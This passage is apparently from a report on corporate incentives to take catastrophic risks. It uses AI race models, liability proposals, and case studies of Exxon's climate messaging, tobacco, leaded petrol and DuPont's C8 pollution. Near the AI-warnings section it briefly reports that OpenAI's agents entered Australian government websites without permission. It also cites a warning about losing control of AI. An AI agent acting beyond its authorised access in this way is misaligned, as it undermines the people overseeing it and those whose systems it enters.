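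In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), Leo Strine nevertheless favours strict liability for AI, at least at first. He thinks victims cannot be expected to prove that an AI system acted unreasonably, and that a company's ignorance of how its system works should be "the exact opposite of a defense". Companies might later earn a fault-based defence by producing reliable evidence that their systems are safer than human decision-making alone. If a company could not pay, he would pass liability up the chain of ownership until it reached a well-funded entity with human investors and a human governing body. If the owner at the top could not pay either, its individual investors would have to.

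Strine also dismisses as nonsense the idea that shareholders are "residual claimants", who profit only after the company has met its obligations to everybody else. Companies pay out profits all the time, and shareholders often recover their whole investment and more from companies that never pay for the damage their products did. In the example, if the company had paid out half its value before the accident, only $50 billion would remain for the victims, and its break-even risk would rise to 40%.

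Strine's proposal would do most good where the harm is large but somebody could pay for it, such as when a rich parent company puts a risky product into a poorly funded subsidiary. It would work less well for a $10 trillion accident, which would exhaust most investors' assets, and no court can compensate people who have died. The proposal would also make it harder to raise money from ordinary savers. Shavell lists two remedies that do not depend on a company's assets. Regulators can require precautions in advance, if they know which ones to require, and executives can face prison under criminal law. But Strine worries about corporate influence over regulation, which also undermines Friedman's division of labour between companies and governments.

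### What the company itself can lose

Recklessness can badly hurt a company even if no disaster happens. In the race model of *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a developer earns nothing if customers find out that it has skipped precautions. The hypothetical company would wait if it saw more than a 20% chance that a hasty launch would be exposed and ruin it. Reputation can restrain a company better than liability does, because exposure is usually much more likely than catastrophe.

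Customers, however, mostly punish companies for harming customers. A model that serves its users well may keep most of them even if it endangers other people. Harm can also be discovered too late to matter to the managers responsible. People harmed by the chemical DuPont used to make Teflon, for example, waited decades to get to court.

The hope of repeat business gives a company more to lose, and its share price already reflects those future sales. A company worth $2 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value when it listed, would break even at a 1% risk of losing everything if launching early still gained it only $20 billion. If the gain grew in proportion to the company, to $400 billion, the break-even risk would be back at 20%. The break-even risk depends on the size of the gain relative to what the company stands to lose, so a struggling company is more dangerous than a thriving one. A company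 worth only $20 billion would take almost any risk to earn another $20 billion. People in a laboratory seem to behave similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind in the race were more inclined to choose unsafe development.

### Shareholders as victims and as people with a conscience

Suppose that the shareholders would lose not only their shares but also 1% of the $10 trillion harm, through their homes, health or other investments. They would then stand to lose $200 billion in an accident instead of $100 billion, and would break even at a risk of 10%. If they would suffer a tenth of the harm, they would break even at about 1.8%. If the accident would kill them, many would refuse even a 1% risk, because few rich people would accept that chance of death to make one of their investments worth 20% more.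 But each would still be considering only the risk to their own life, not to other people's. Directors who follow Delaware law as Travis Laster described it also look to the value of the company's shares, not to other harms its shareholders might suffer.

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, assume that shareholders escape the damage but care about the people who do not. Someone who pays extra for an electric car to reduce pollution, they argue, may well want the companies he owns to reduce pollution too. In their model, each shareholder feels responsible for a share of the harm that matches his share of the company, and gives this harm some weight between 0 (he cares only about money) and 1 (he cares about other people's losses as much as his own). He votes for the cleaner option if

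weight > profit given up ÷ harm avoided.

In the worked example, waiting reduces expected profit by $19 billion and expected harm to outsiders by about $99 billion. Any shareholder whose weight is above 19% will therefore vote to wait, even though waiting lowers the value of his shares.

Friedman's followers would reply that the company should make the money and let shareholders give it to whatever causes they like. Hart and Zingales agree about charitable donations, since shareholders can make those just as well themselves. They disagree when the profit is inseparable from the harm. For example, if Walmart sells high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings, shareholders who spend the profits on gun control may achieve less than the company would by not selling the magazines. Likewise, nobody could use the invented company's $20 billion to undo a $10 trillion accident.

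Caring shareholders may still lose control to people who care less. Suppose the invented company decides to wait, which makes it worth $100 billion, when launching would make it worth $119 billion. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy the company for $110 billion, and announces that once he has a majority he will force out the remaining shareholders at a price that values the company at $105 billion. Each shareholder reasons that his own decision will not settle the outcome. If the bid succeeds, he does better by having sold. If it fails, he can sell at the bid price and buy back at the lower market price. So everybody sells, including people who would have voted against launching. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift", and point out that nobody has a matching financial reason to buy a reckless company and make it careful.

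They concede that American courts and takeover defences have since made such bids difficult, and they recommend letting shareholders vote on questions of this kind. Votes would achieve little at SpaceX, where Elon Musk holds a firm majority of the voting power. A founder with that much control doesn't have to fear a hostile bidder, but the company's caution then depends on how much weight he gives to the interests of strangers.

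### Rivals

Now suppose a rival will launch a similar model whatever the company does. If each launch brings its own 1% risk of an accident, waiting still spares society about $100 billion in expected harm. But if the rival would serve the same customers with an equally dangerous model, waiting costs the company $20 billion and protects nobody. Even a company that cared equally about everyone might then launch. Executives who say somebody else will build the technology anyway are assuming that their restraint would not reduce the danger, which is seldom obvious.

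Hart and Zingales find that competition can sometimes make restraint easier because it lowers profits, leaving a careful company with less to give up. But with only two companies, a careful one may lose the whole market to a rival that does more damage. They leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that someone else would otherwise do.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does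 not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut has added ε to the chance of disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain, ε*se*/μ, equals the loss, ε/*n*. This gives

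*s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A higher μ means more safety, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
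| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information about teams' capabilities raises the danger, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. Adding teams usually raises the danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, with μ = 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take the extra risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

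None of this is a good argument against making companies publish their safety tests. The teams in the model learn how strong their rivals are but already know exactly how dangerous their own choices are. Real companies lack that exact knowledge, and published tests could help them and everyone else find out.

Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons why companies race. Each counts only part of the danger its speed creates, and each wants to reach a commercial prize before the others. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they chose a common pace that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. Removing only the reward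 for arriving first would lower the chance from 75% to 12%. If that reward remained but each company counted all the danger its own research adds, the chance would be 33%.

The companies that choose a common pace are still selfish, since they ignore everyone outside the industry. They slow down because a catastrophe would destroy their own businesses and because going faster no longer wins customers from rivals. So a large part of the danger in this model comes from competition, and would remain even if the companies wanted something other than money. The percentages deserve little weight, because Gan took the 75% from other researchers' worked example and chose the strength of competition to produce the assumed racing speed.

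In the same model, requiring every company to devote 25% of its computing to safety instead of 5% would lower the chance of catastrophe only to about 54%, because the companies would respond by racing faster. One company slowing down alone also achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. The companies could try to agree on a slower pace, but chatbot subscribers have already brought an antitrust suit against four of them over an alleged slowdown agreement.

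### Which results apply to states

Some of these predictions concern only companies with investors. Shareholders can collect dividends before the harm appears, and a bidder who cares only about money can buy out owners who also care about other things. Limited liability makes a selfish company too willing to take risks, even when it has no rivals. A charity could also be unable to pay for the damage it caused, but if it counted harm to strangers as its own loss, being unable to pay would not make it more willing to launch a risky technology.

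The race model does not depend on profit. Its teams could be companies, universities or countries, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations as one way to reduce enmity. A strong sense of mission may make a team more dangerous. A company convinced that its rivals would misuse AI will see losing to them as a near-disaster, so in this model it will take fewer safety precautions than a company that only wants money and would accept second place.

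A state has no limited liability, but it may care little about foreigners. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. If they would suffer 4% of the harm in the worked example, a government that cared only about them would break even at a 5% risk. That is lower than the company's 20%, but still 25 times the risk that the world as a whole should accept. A government might also expect to gain far more than $20 billion from being first, especially if it wanted a military advantage, and it would then accept an even higher risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable.

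## Company archives: what oil companies knew about climate change and what they said

Burning oil, gas and coal releases carbon dioxide (CO2), which traps heat in the atmosphere, and much of the damage falls on people who had no part in selling or burning the fuel. Economic theory predicts that a company will count its own losses and neglect other people's, but not whether its managers will understand the harm they do or what they will tell the public about it. Company files contain evidence on both questions, and those on Exxon's climate research are among the most complete that outsiders have seen. Exxon merged with Mobil, another American oil company, in 1999 to form ExxonMobil.

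### From research to public doubt

In July 1977 the Exxon scientist James Black briefed the company's management committee on the greenhouse effect. One of his graphs implied that CO2 would make the Earth hotter than it had been in at least 150,000 years. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) quotes an internal Exxon study from 1979. The study stated that, according to the most widely held theory, the trend in fossil fuel use would cause "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050", but that climate models were still very uncertain.

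Exxon's scientists soon built their own models, usually with academics, and published many of the results. In 1982 the company's research arm prepared a confidential briefing that circulated widely among managers. Its best estimate was that doubling the CO2 in the atmosphere would warm the planet by about 1.3 to 3.1 °C. The briefing reported no unambiguous evidence that the Earth was warming yet, and said that nobody was likely to detect a trend before 1995.

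Mobil had similar information. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, cite a 1983 Mobil report that gave a range of 1.7 to 3.3 °C of warming for a doubling of CO2. The report cautioned that governments might restrict fossil fuel use if "urgent national concern" developed. Managers could therefore see climate change as a threat to their business as well as to the public.

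In 1988, the year the NASA scientist James Hansen presented his own projections to Congress, an internal Exxon memo described the company's public relations strategy, which was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Oil companies also worked through coalitions such as the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that lobbied against limits on emissions. Mobil helped write the group's internal 1995 primer on climate science, which dismissed climate sceptics' theories as unconvincing.

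Two years later, as governments prepared to negotiate emissions limits in Kyoto, Mobil ran one of its advertorials, paid advertisements that resemble editorials, in the *New York Times*. It argued that "The science of climate change is too uncertain to mandate a plan of action". In 2000 ExxonMobil ran another, "Unsettled Science", with a graph of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea. Lloyd Keigwin, the oceanographer whose data it used, called this "very misleading", because one part of the Atlantic does not represent the planet.

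By the early 2000s, ExxonMobil's scientists and its chief executive were contradicting each other. In a 2001 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, concluded that human activities had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. ExxonMobil's Haroon Kheshgi helped write the report. A year later Lee Raymond, the chief executive, said the company did not believe science had demonstrated the link between fossil fuels and warming.

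ExxonMobil's position then changed gradually. From 2005 the company more often accepted in its advertorials that there was a problem. But 14 of the 15 advertorials that did so only implied it, typically by discussing energy efficiency, and 13 used the word "risk". The company says it has supported a carbon tax since 2009, provided the government does not keep the revenue. In 2013 Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, still called climate models "not competent".

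### How accurate the projections were

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes measured how good the company's knowledge of global warming was, which goes further than showing that its staff had read about a theory. They searched 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed papers that ExxonMobil scientists wrote or co-wrote between 1982 and 2014. Twelve of these documents contained a total of 16 temperature projections. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections and taken the other four from outside research.

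The researchers compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019 at the latest. Their simpler measure was warming per decade. But a good climate model can get this wrong because somebody misjudged how much fuel the world would burn. They therefore also calculated how much warming each projection implied for a given increase in the heat-trapping effect of greenhouse gases. If Δ*T* is the warming and Δ*F* the increase in that effect, in watts per square metre, then

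implied warming from doubled CO2 = 3.7 × Δ*T*/Δ*F*.

Where a document gave only CO2 levels, they calculated Δ*F* as 5.35 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later level to the earlier one. For example, if a model projected 0.6 °C of warming while CO2 rose from 340 to 410 parts per million, Δ*F* is about 1.0, and the implied warming from a doubling of CO2 is about 2.2 °C.

A projection counted as accurate if it did not differ significantly from the observed figure at the 95% level. Ten of the 16 projections (63%) were accurate on warming per decade and 12 (75%) on the second measure. Some documents contained several projections from one model, with higher and lower emissions. If each graph or table is counted once, ten of 12 (83%) were accurate on warming per decade and nine (75%) on the second measure. The published range of 63 to 83% comes from these counts.

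Forecasts with wide error bars pass this test more easily, so the researchers also gave each projection a skill score. A score of 100% means perfect agreement with the observations, and zero means the projection was no better than assuming that temperatures would not change. The average was 67% on both measures. On warming per decade, the projections from ExxonMobil's own models averaged 72%. The 1982 briefing's main projection scored 82%, although it narrowly failed the accuracy test. The 1977 projection overestimated warming, and on the second measure it did worse than assuming no change.

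For comparison, 18 projections from academic and government scientists had an average score of 69%, and Hansen's three 1988 projections scored between 38% and 66% on warming per decade. ExxonMobil's projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04 °C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19 ± 0.03 °C for the academic and government models. Supran and colleagues also collected the company's predictions of when scientists could detect human-caused warming. The median prediction was 2000, give or take five years, and the IPCC announced in 1995 that scientists had detected it.

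Exxon knew about as much about climate change as academic and government scientists did. Its managers had good reason to believe those scientists, because their own staff had reached the same results. In 2015 Tillerson said that nobody really knew how the climate effects of 600 parts per million of CO2 would differ from those of 450. In 1982 the company had projected a difference of 1.3 °C.

The evidence on other companies is thinner. Supran and colleagues cite archival research showing that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main US trade association, knew of possible human-caused warming by the 1950s, the French company Total by the 1970s and Shell by the 1980s. Awareness of a possible danger is much weaker evidence of what a company knew than a tested forecast, and nobody has scored these organisations' projections in the same way.

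### Private and public statements

In a 2017 study, Supran and Oreskes compared what Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil told different audiences. They examined 187 documents, including 36 advertorials published in the *New York Times* between 1989 and 2004, and recorded whether each accepted or doubted that global warming was real and caused by people. They treated doubt about whether the world was warming as reasonable up to 1990, and doubt about the human cause as reasonable up to 1995, and did not count either against a document.

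| Type of document | Number | Took a position on the cause | Accepted human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Peer-reviewed | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Other publications, such as speeches and reports | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 (81%) expressed only doubt. Twenty-four of the documents discussed the possibility that fossil fuel reserves might lose their value if governments limited warming, but no advertorial did.

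Without the allowance for reasonable doubt, 11 of 18 internal documents (61%) both accepted and doubted human-caused warming, three only accepted it and four only doubted it. The memos therefore expressed much more doubt than the 80% figure suggests. Most of them also predate the advertorials, since only four of the 20 that took a position date from 1989 or later. But the scientific case for human-caused warming grew stronger in the 1990s, so the companies had less reason for doubt when they advertised it than when their staff wrote the memos. The advertorials also repeated the uncertainty in the memos but left out the warming that staff expected.

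### ExxonMobil's defence

In October 2015, ExxonMobil responded to press reports about its files by saying that activists had "deliberately cherry-picked statements" to suggest that its researchers had reached firm conclusions decades earlier. It pointed out that its scientists had published more than 50 peer-reviewed papers and helped write four IPCC reports. It also acknowledged that it had belonged to coalitions that opposed what it called ineffective climate policies.

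Much of this is right. Supran and Oreskes agree that the company's research reflected the science of its time, and they do not accuse the company of suppressing it. They object to how the company used advertising. A company can publish honestly in journals that few non-scientists read and still mislead a newspaper's much larger audience.

In 2020, Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, published a comment on the 2017 study in the same journal. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* summarises his objections. He argued that the study had attributed Mobil's advertorials to Exxon and had examined only a tiny share of the advertorials, selected by the campaign group Greenpeace. He also cited a critical review by an academic. According to Supran and Oreskes, he did not disclose that ExxonMobil had paid for it.

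The objection about the sample was fair, and Supran and Oreskes answered it in a 2020 addendum. They searched newspaper archives, screened 1,448 advertisements, and found 39 advertorials from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on the cause of warming. Of these, 28 (72%) expressed only doubt, which is lower than the original 81% but still a large majority.

Swarup's point about Mobil also has some merit. Before the merger, most of the research in the files was Exxon's and the advertorials were Mobil's, so part of the contrast between the research and the advertorials is a contrast between two companies. However, Exxon's 1988 memo recommended stressing uncertainty, and Mobil had its 1983 report and the 1995 primer. The merged company also continued to promote doubt in its advertisements while its scientists published papers that accepted human-caused warming.

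The critics are not neutral. Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, testified at official hearings and supported campaigns for investors to sell fossil fuel shares. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the 2017 study. Funders of separate reporting on Exxon at Columbia University wrote in The New York Review of Books that they hoped it would build support for strong climate policies. ExxonMobil's *Understanding the #ExxonKnew controversy* (2021) calls the affair a coordinated campaign to stigmatise the company. Oreskes and Supran had argued in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2017) that objectivity means using objective methods and being willing to change one's mind, not lacking opinions.

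These connections matter little for the accuracy of the projections, because anybody can compare a published graph with temperature records. They matter more for judgements about whether an advertisement expresses doubt, although the two researchers agreed on about 90% of these when they classified a sample separately. The selection of documents is a bigger problem. ExxonMobil later gave New York's attorney general millions of pages, but only 32 internal documents were public when the studies were done, and journalists investigating the company had uncovered most of them. ExxonMobil itself posted 22 of the 32 and invited people to read them all. If the unpublished files would make the company look better, it has had a strong reason to release them.

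### What the courts have and have not decided

ExxonMobil won the first of these disputes to reach a verdict. New York's attorney general accused it of misleading investors between 2013 and 2016 about how it accounted for future climate rules in its business planning. The company used one assumed cost of carbon emissions to forecast energy demand and another to evaluate particular projects. After a twelve-day trial, Ostrager (2019) ruled in *People v Exxon Mobil Corp* that the state had not proved any misstatement that would have mattered to a reasonable investor.

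The company won clearly. The attorney general lost despite not having to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone had relied on what it said, and had withdrawn two more demanding fraud claims at the end of the trial. But the judge was not deciding whether Exxon or Mobil had misled the public about climate science in the 1990s. He wrote that "this is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case", and that he did not intend to absolve the company of responsibility for its emissions. Securities law protects people who buy shares rather than people whose houses flood, and shareholders may even have profited from doubt about climate science.

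About two dozen cities and counties and nine states are now suing oil companies for climate damage. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor, a Canadian oil company, in 2018, alleging that the companies deceived the public about fossil fuels and should help pay for the resulting harm. Colorado's supreme court let the case proceed in May 2025, and the companies appealed to the US Supreme Court, which heard arguments on 5 October 2026. Mondaq's *Climate Change and State Authority* notes that the Court has never before considered whether federal law bars such suits.

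The companies argue that Colorado cannot apply its law to global emissions. Boulder replies that it is seeking compensation for local injuries caused partly by deception, and is not trying to regulate emissions elsewhere. According to National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County*, several justices asked whether the case had come to them too early, so the Court may send it back without settling the main question. A decision is not expected before spring 2027, according to KSUT's *SCOTUS hears arguments on whether Colorado or federal court should hear Boulder* (2026).

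Lower courts disagree about whether these suits can proceed. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Review of Boulder Case Could Shape the Future of Climate* reports that a judge in Hawaii has refused to end Honolulu's suit before trial, while New Jersey's appeal against the dismissal of its case is on hold until the Supreme Court rules. According to National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder Brings Future of State Climate Litigation Before Supreme Court*, Maryland's highest court dismissed three suits in 2026 because it thought local governments were using state law to regulate global conduct. If the Supreme Court takes the same view, most of these cases could end without a jury deciding whether the companies deceived people.

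The federal government supports the companies in the Boulder case, even as it weakens its own power to regulate greenhouse gases. Liability and regulation, the two remedies economists propose for an externality, could therefore both fail. *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026) also links to a report that Republicans in Congress have introduced bills to shield the industry from such suits.

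### How doubt delays rules

Milton Friedman thought that governments should deal with pollution and that companies should not deceive people. A follower could condemn the advertorials without giving up shareholder value as a goal. But the same goal gives managers a reason to mislead people when rules would be expensive. Suppose a rule would cost a company $1 billion a year. A $50 million advertising campaign pays for itself if it raises the chance of a one-year delay by more than five percentage points. The campaign can work by persuading people that it is too early to act, even if they accept that the danger is real.

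Many of the advertorials made that case. Supran and Oreskes found 77 that took a position on climate change, and 45 of them (58%) expressed doubt that the problem could be solved at an acceptable cost, compared with 4% of the peer-reviewed papers. This kind of doubt is harder to call dishonest, because reasonable people disagree about costs. It also stayed useful to the company for longer, because it outlasted the scientific argument over whether people were causing the warming.

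The archives are good evidence that managers wanted to weaken the case for rules, but it is much less certain how much delay the advertising caused. In a 1983 report quoted by *The Nation*, Mobil's press office congratulated itself on a "substantial change" in the editorials of the *New York Times* towards the company's positions, but admitted that it could not prove a direct relationship with its advertising. Voters' dislike of expensive fuel may also explain some of the delay, and governments had their own scientists, who knew as much as Exxon's. The archives also do not establish that only companies with shareholders behave like this, because the studies did not compare ExxonMobil with a state-owned oil producer.

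### What changes when companies warn openly

Unlike the oil companies, the leading AI companies warn of catastrophe themselves, as Anthropic did in its prospectus. ExxonMobil's scientists estimated how much more carbon the world could burn while keeping warming below 2 °C, but Supran and colleagues found no sign that the company had told investors or the public about that limit. An AI executive who has warned of disaster in public cannot easily tell legislators later that the danger is a myth. The warnings are also some evidence of sincerity, because they invite regulation, which the oil companies' advertising was meant to prevent.

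Warnings can also serve the company. Saying that a product could transform or destroy the world advertises how powerful it is. A warning in a prospectus makes it harder for investors to complain later that nobody told them, and a warning about the whole industry doesn't commit any particular company to anything.

Warnings also don't change the incentive to take risks unless they lead to new rules, greater liability or fewer customers. Without those effects, the company in the earlier worked example would still launch at any accident risk below 20%, even if its chief executive announced the risk on television.

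Even when AI companies warn openly about the technology, outsiders can lack information about particular models. Climate scientists did not need Exxon's files to measure CO2 or build climate models as good as the company's. Outsiders who study AI usually cannot examine an unreleased model, so they depend on its developer to tell them how it behaved in tests or what its agents did without permission. An AI company therefore has less need to dispute the science than Mobil had. It can agree that AI is dangerous in general but stay quiet or report late about a specific danger, as OpenAI did when its agents entered Australian government websites.

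ExxonMobil later spoke of climate risk and endorsed a carbon tax while its chief executive kept disparaging climate models. That record is a reason not to treat a company's general candour as support for effective rules. A better test of an AI company is whether it supports a specific rule that would delay its own models or expose its own failures. The AI company's internal files would be better evidence than its speeches, but such files can stay secret for decades. Journalists did not uncover Exxon's early briefings until 2015, 38 years after Black addressed the management committee. Independent auditors inside AI companies, which some of the industry's leaders have requested, could bring such evidence out much sooner.

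## Tobacco, lead, chemicals and social media: does the pattern hold?

Exxon and Mobil knew of a danger, advertised doubt about it and went on selling fuel for decades. This behaviour could be peculiar to oil, which every economy needed. Cigarettes, leaded petrol, a chemical used to make Teflon, and social media are useful comparisons because good records show what people inside the companies knew or argued at the time.

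### Tobacco

In December 1953, soon after researchers reported that cigarette tar caused cancer in mice, the heads of the main American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. The next month they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, promised to pay for research, and called people's health "paramount to every other consideration in our business".

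In 1999 the Justice Department brought a civil case, *United States v. Philip Morris*, against tobacco companies. Judge Gladys Kessler found in 2006 that they had broken federal racketeering law by defrauding smokers for half a century. Their own scientists had accepted the link between smoking and cancer while the companies disputed it in public. In 1963 the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1994 seven tobacco chief executives told Congress they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Kessler also found that the companies had marketed cigarettes to teenagers and promoted "light" brands as less harmful when they knew otherwise.

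Kessler found that the tobacco companies had agreed informally not to do certain health research in their own laboratories and not to compete over whose cigarettes were safer. This agreement protected the product from scrutiny, whereas in the race models, competition makes companies reckless and an agreement to slow down would help.

Leaked documents and state lawsuits ended the public denials. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. They raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack the same month, so smokers bore much of the cost. The Justice Department also sought $280 billion in past profits, but an appeals court ruled that the racketeering law allowed only remedies against future violations. Judge Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections, but their appeals delayed publication until November 2017.

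One tobacco company, Liggett, broke with the rest of the industry. It settled with several states in 1996 and soon admitted that smoking is addictive and causes cancer. Kessler imposed no remedy on it. With about 2% of the market, Liggett had much less to lose from the truth than Philip Morris did, and its candour got it a cheap settlement.

### Leaded petrol

Secrecy mattered less with lead, because scientists warned about it publicly from the beginning. Engineers at General Motors (GM) discovered in 1921 that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey, Exxon's predecessor, formed the Ethyl company in 1924 to sell it. That October, five workers who handled the additive at a Standard Oil refinery died, some of them after hallucinations and convulsions, and about 35 others fell ill. More workers died at plants run by DuPont and GM.

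The Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925, and Ethyl suspended sales. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that exhaust fumes would poison people so slowly that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before anybody noticed. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, said the company would stop if somebody demonstrated an actual danger to the public, but should not give up a useful product over a possible danger.

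A committee of experts then examined 252 men in Ohio, mostly drivers and garage workers. After about seven months it reported no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might give a different result and urged the government to keep studying the question. The government did not, and for about four decades much of the research came from Kehoe's laboratory, which Ethyl, GM and DuPont helped to fund.

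Kehoe's standard keeps a product on sale until somebody proves harm, and in this case the people best placed to look for proof worked for the sellers. The standard sounds reasonable, and a company can apply it without lying. An AI company applies the same standard if it will delay a model only after somebody shows that the model is dangerous.

In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had measured lead in ocean water and rocks, argued that modern Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount. But the politics changed partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which car makers needed to meet new limits on exhaust fumes. GM, the country's largest car maker, had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and by 1970 it wanted unleaded fuel. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered reductions in 1973, Ethyl lost its court challenge in 1976, and a full ban on leaded petrol for road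 vehicles took effect in 1996. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990.

### C8 at DuPont

DuPont used a chemical called PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. C8 does not break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood. Between 1951 and 2003 the plant released more than 1.7 million pounds of it into the air, the ground and the Ohio River. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reconstructs the company's reasoning from thousands of internal documents that came out through lawsuits, including a memo about a May 1984 meeting.

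DuPont's chief toxicologist had found by the early 1960s that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1981 the supplier, 3M, reported defects in the eyes and nostrils of exposed rat fetuses. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven workers who had handled C8 while pregnant, and two of the babies had similar defects. The company moved women out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the neighbours. In 1984 it sent employees to quietly collect tap water from their homes and public fountains, and the samples contained C8.

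The heads of nine DuPont business units met to decide what to do about C8. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping its use, but the executives worried about losing a very profitable business. Another option was to keep using C8 and burn the waste in an incinerator, which would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. The executives decided to keep using C8 without an incinerator, and DuPont more than doubled its production.

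Shapira and Zingales convert the costs of each option into 1984 dollars. At their real interest rate of 5.6%, the incinerator would have cost about $1 million to build and $18 million to run indefinitely. To estimate the harm, they count only extra cases of six diseases among the 70,000 people living in the nearest water districts, and value each life lost at $3.6 million. They leave out damage to the environment and to everybody else, so the true cost of the harm is probably much higher.

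| Option in 1984 | Cost to DuPont | Harm to neighbours from new emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using C8 | About $1.1 billion in lost profits | None |
| Keep using it and burn the waste | $18.8 million | Much reduced |
| Keep using it without burning the waste | Later penalties, if anybody finds out | At least $369 million |

On these figures, the incinerator was clearly the best choice for society because it would have prevented harm worth about 20 times its cost. Stopping production is harder to justify because the lost profits exceed this low estimate of the harm.

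DuPont eventually paid about $1.1 billion in penalties, settlements and related health costs. But most of that was decades away in 1984, when a safe investment paid 9.8% a year. At that rate the largest settlement, $670 million in 2017, was worth only about $31 million in 1984, and all the payments together were worth about $100 million. A manager who cared only about shareholder value would therefore build the incinerator if

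chance of being caught × $100 million > $18.8 million,

which means a chance above 19%. If every payment had come ten years earlier, they would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and the threshold would have been 7.4%.

Later settlements change this less than their size suggests. In 2023 DuPont and two companies split off from it agreed to pay American water suppliers $1.185 billion over C8 and related chemicals. Discounted to 1984 at 9.8% a year, that adds about $31 million, which would lower the threshold from 19% to about 14%.

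Shapira and Zingales think that DuPont's managers in 1984 would have put the chance of being caught below 19%, because several unlikely things had to happen. A family of farmers whose cattle had died found a lawyer, Robert Bilott, who normally defended chemical companies and knew how to search their files. DuPont's staff did not realise that personal messages sent through the company's servers could end up in court. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Bilott's team used settlement money to pay residents $400 each to give blood and answer questions, which produced a study of about 65,000 people. If these four events were independent and each had a 50% chance, all four would happen about 6% of the time.

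That arithmetic is less convincing than the rest of the paper. It gives the probability that the pollution would be exposed in one particular way, but another lawyer or a whistleblower could have exposed it differently. Some of the four events also increased the penalties but weren't necessary for the pollution to be discovered. The threshold is more secure, and so is the conclusion that a long delay can make even a very large penalty cheap.

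The documents also don't prove that the executives made this calculation. The memo recorded a consensus that low-level exposure to C8 was not a health hazard, although it omitted important evidence. Bilott questioned a former DuPont chief executive and thought the man had not known about the worst findings at the time. DuPont was partly responsible for its executives' ignorance. When its scientists asked for money to study the effects of C8 in 1991, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". A company lawyer also held workshops on what not to write down.

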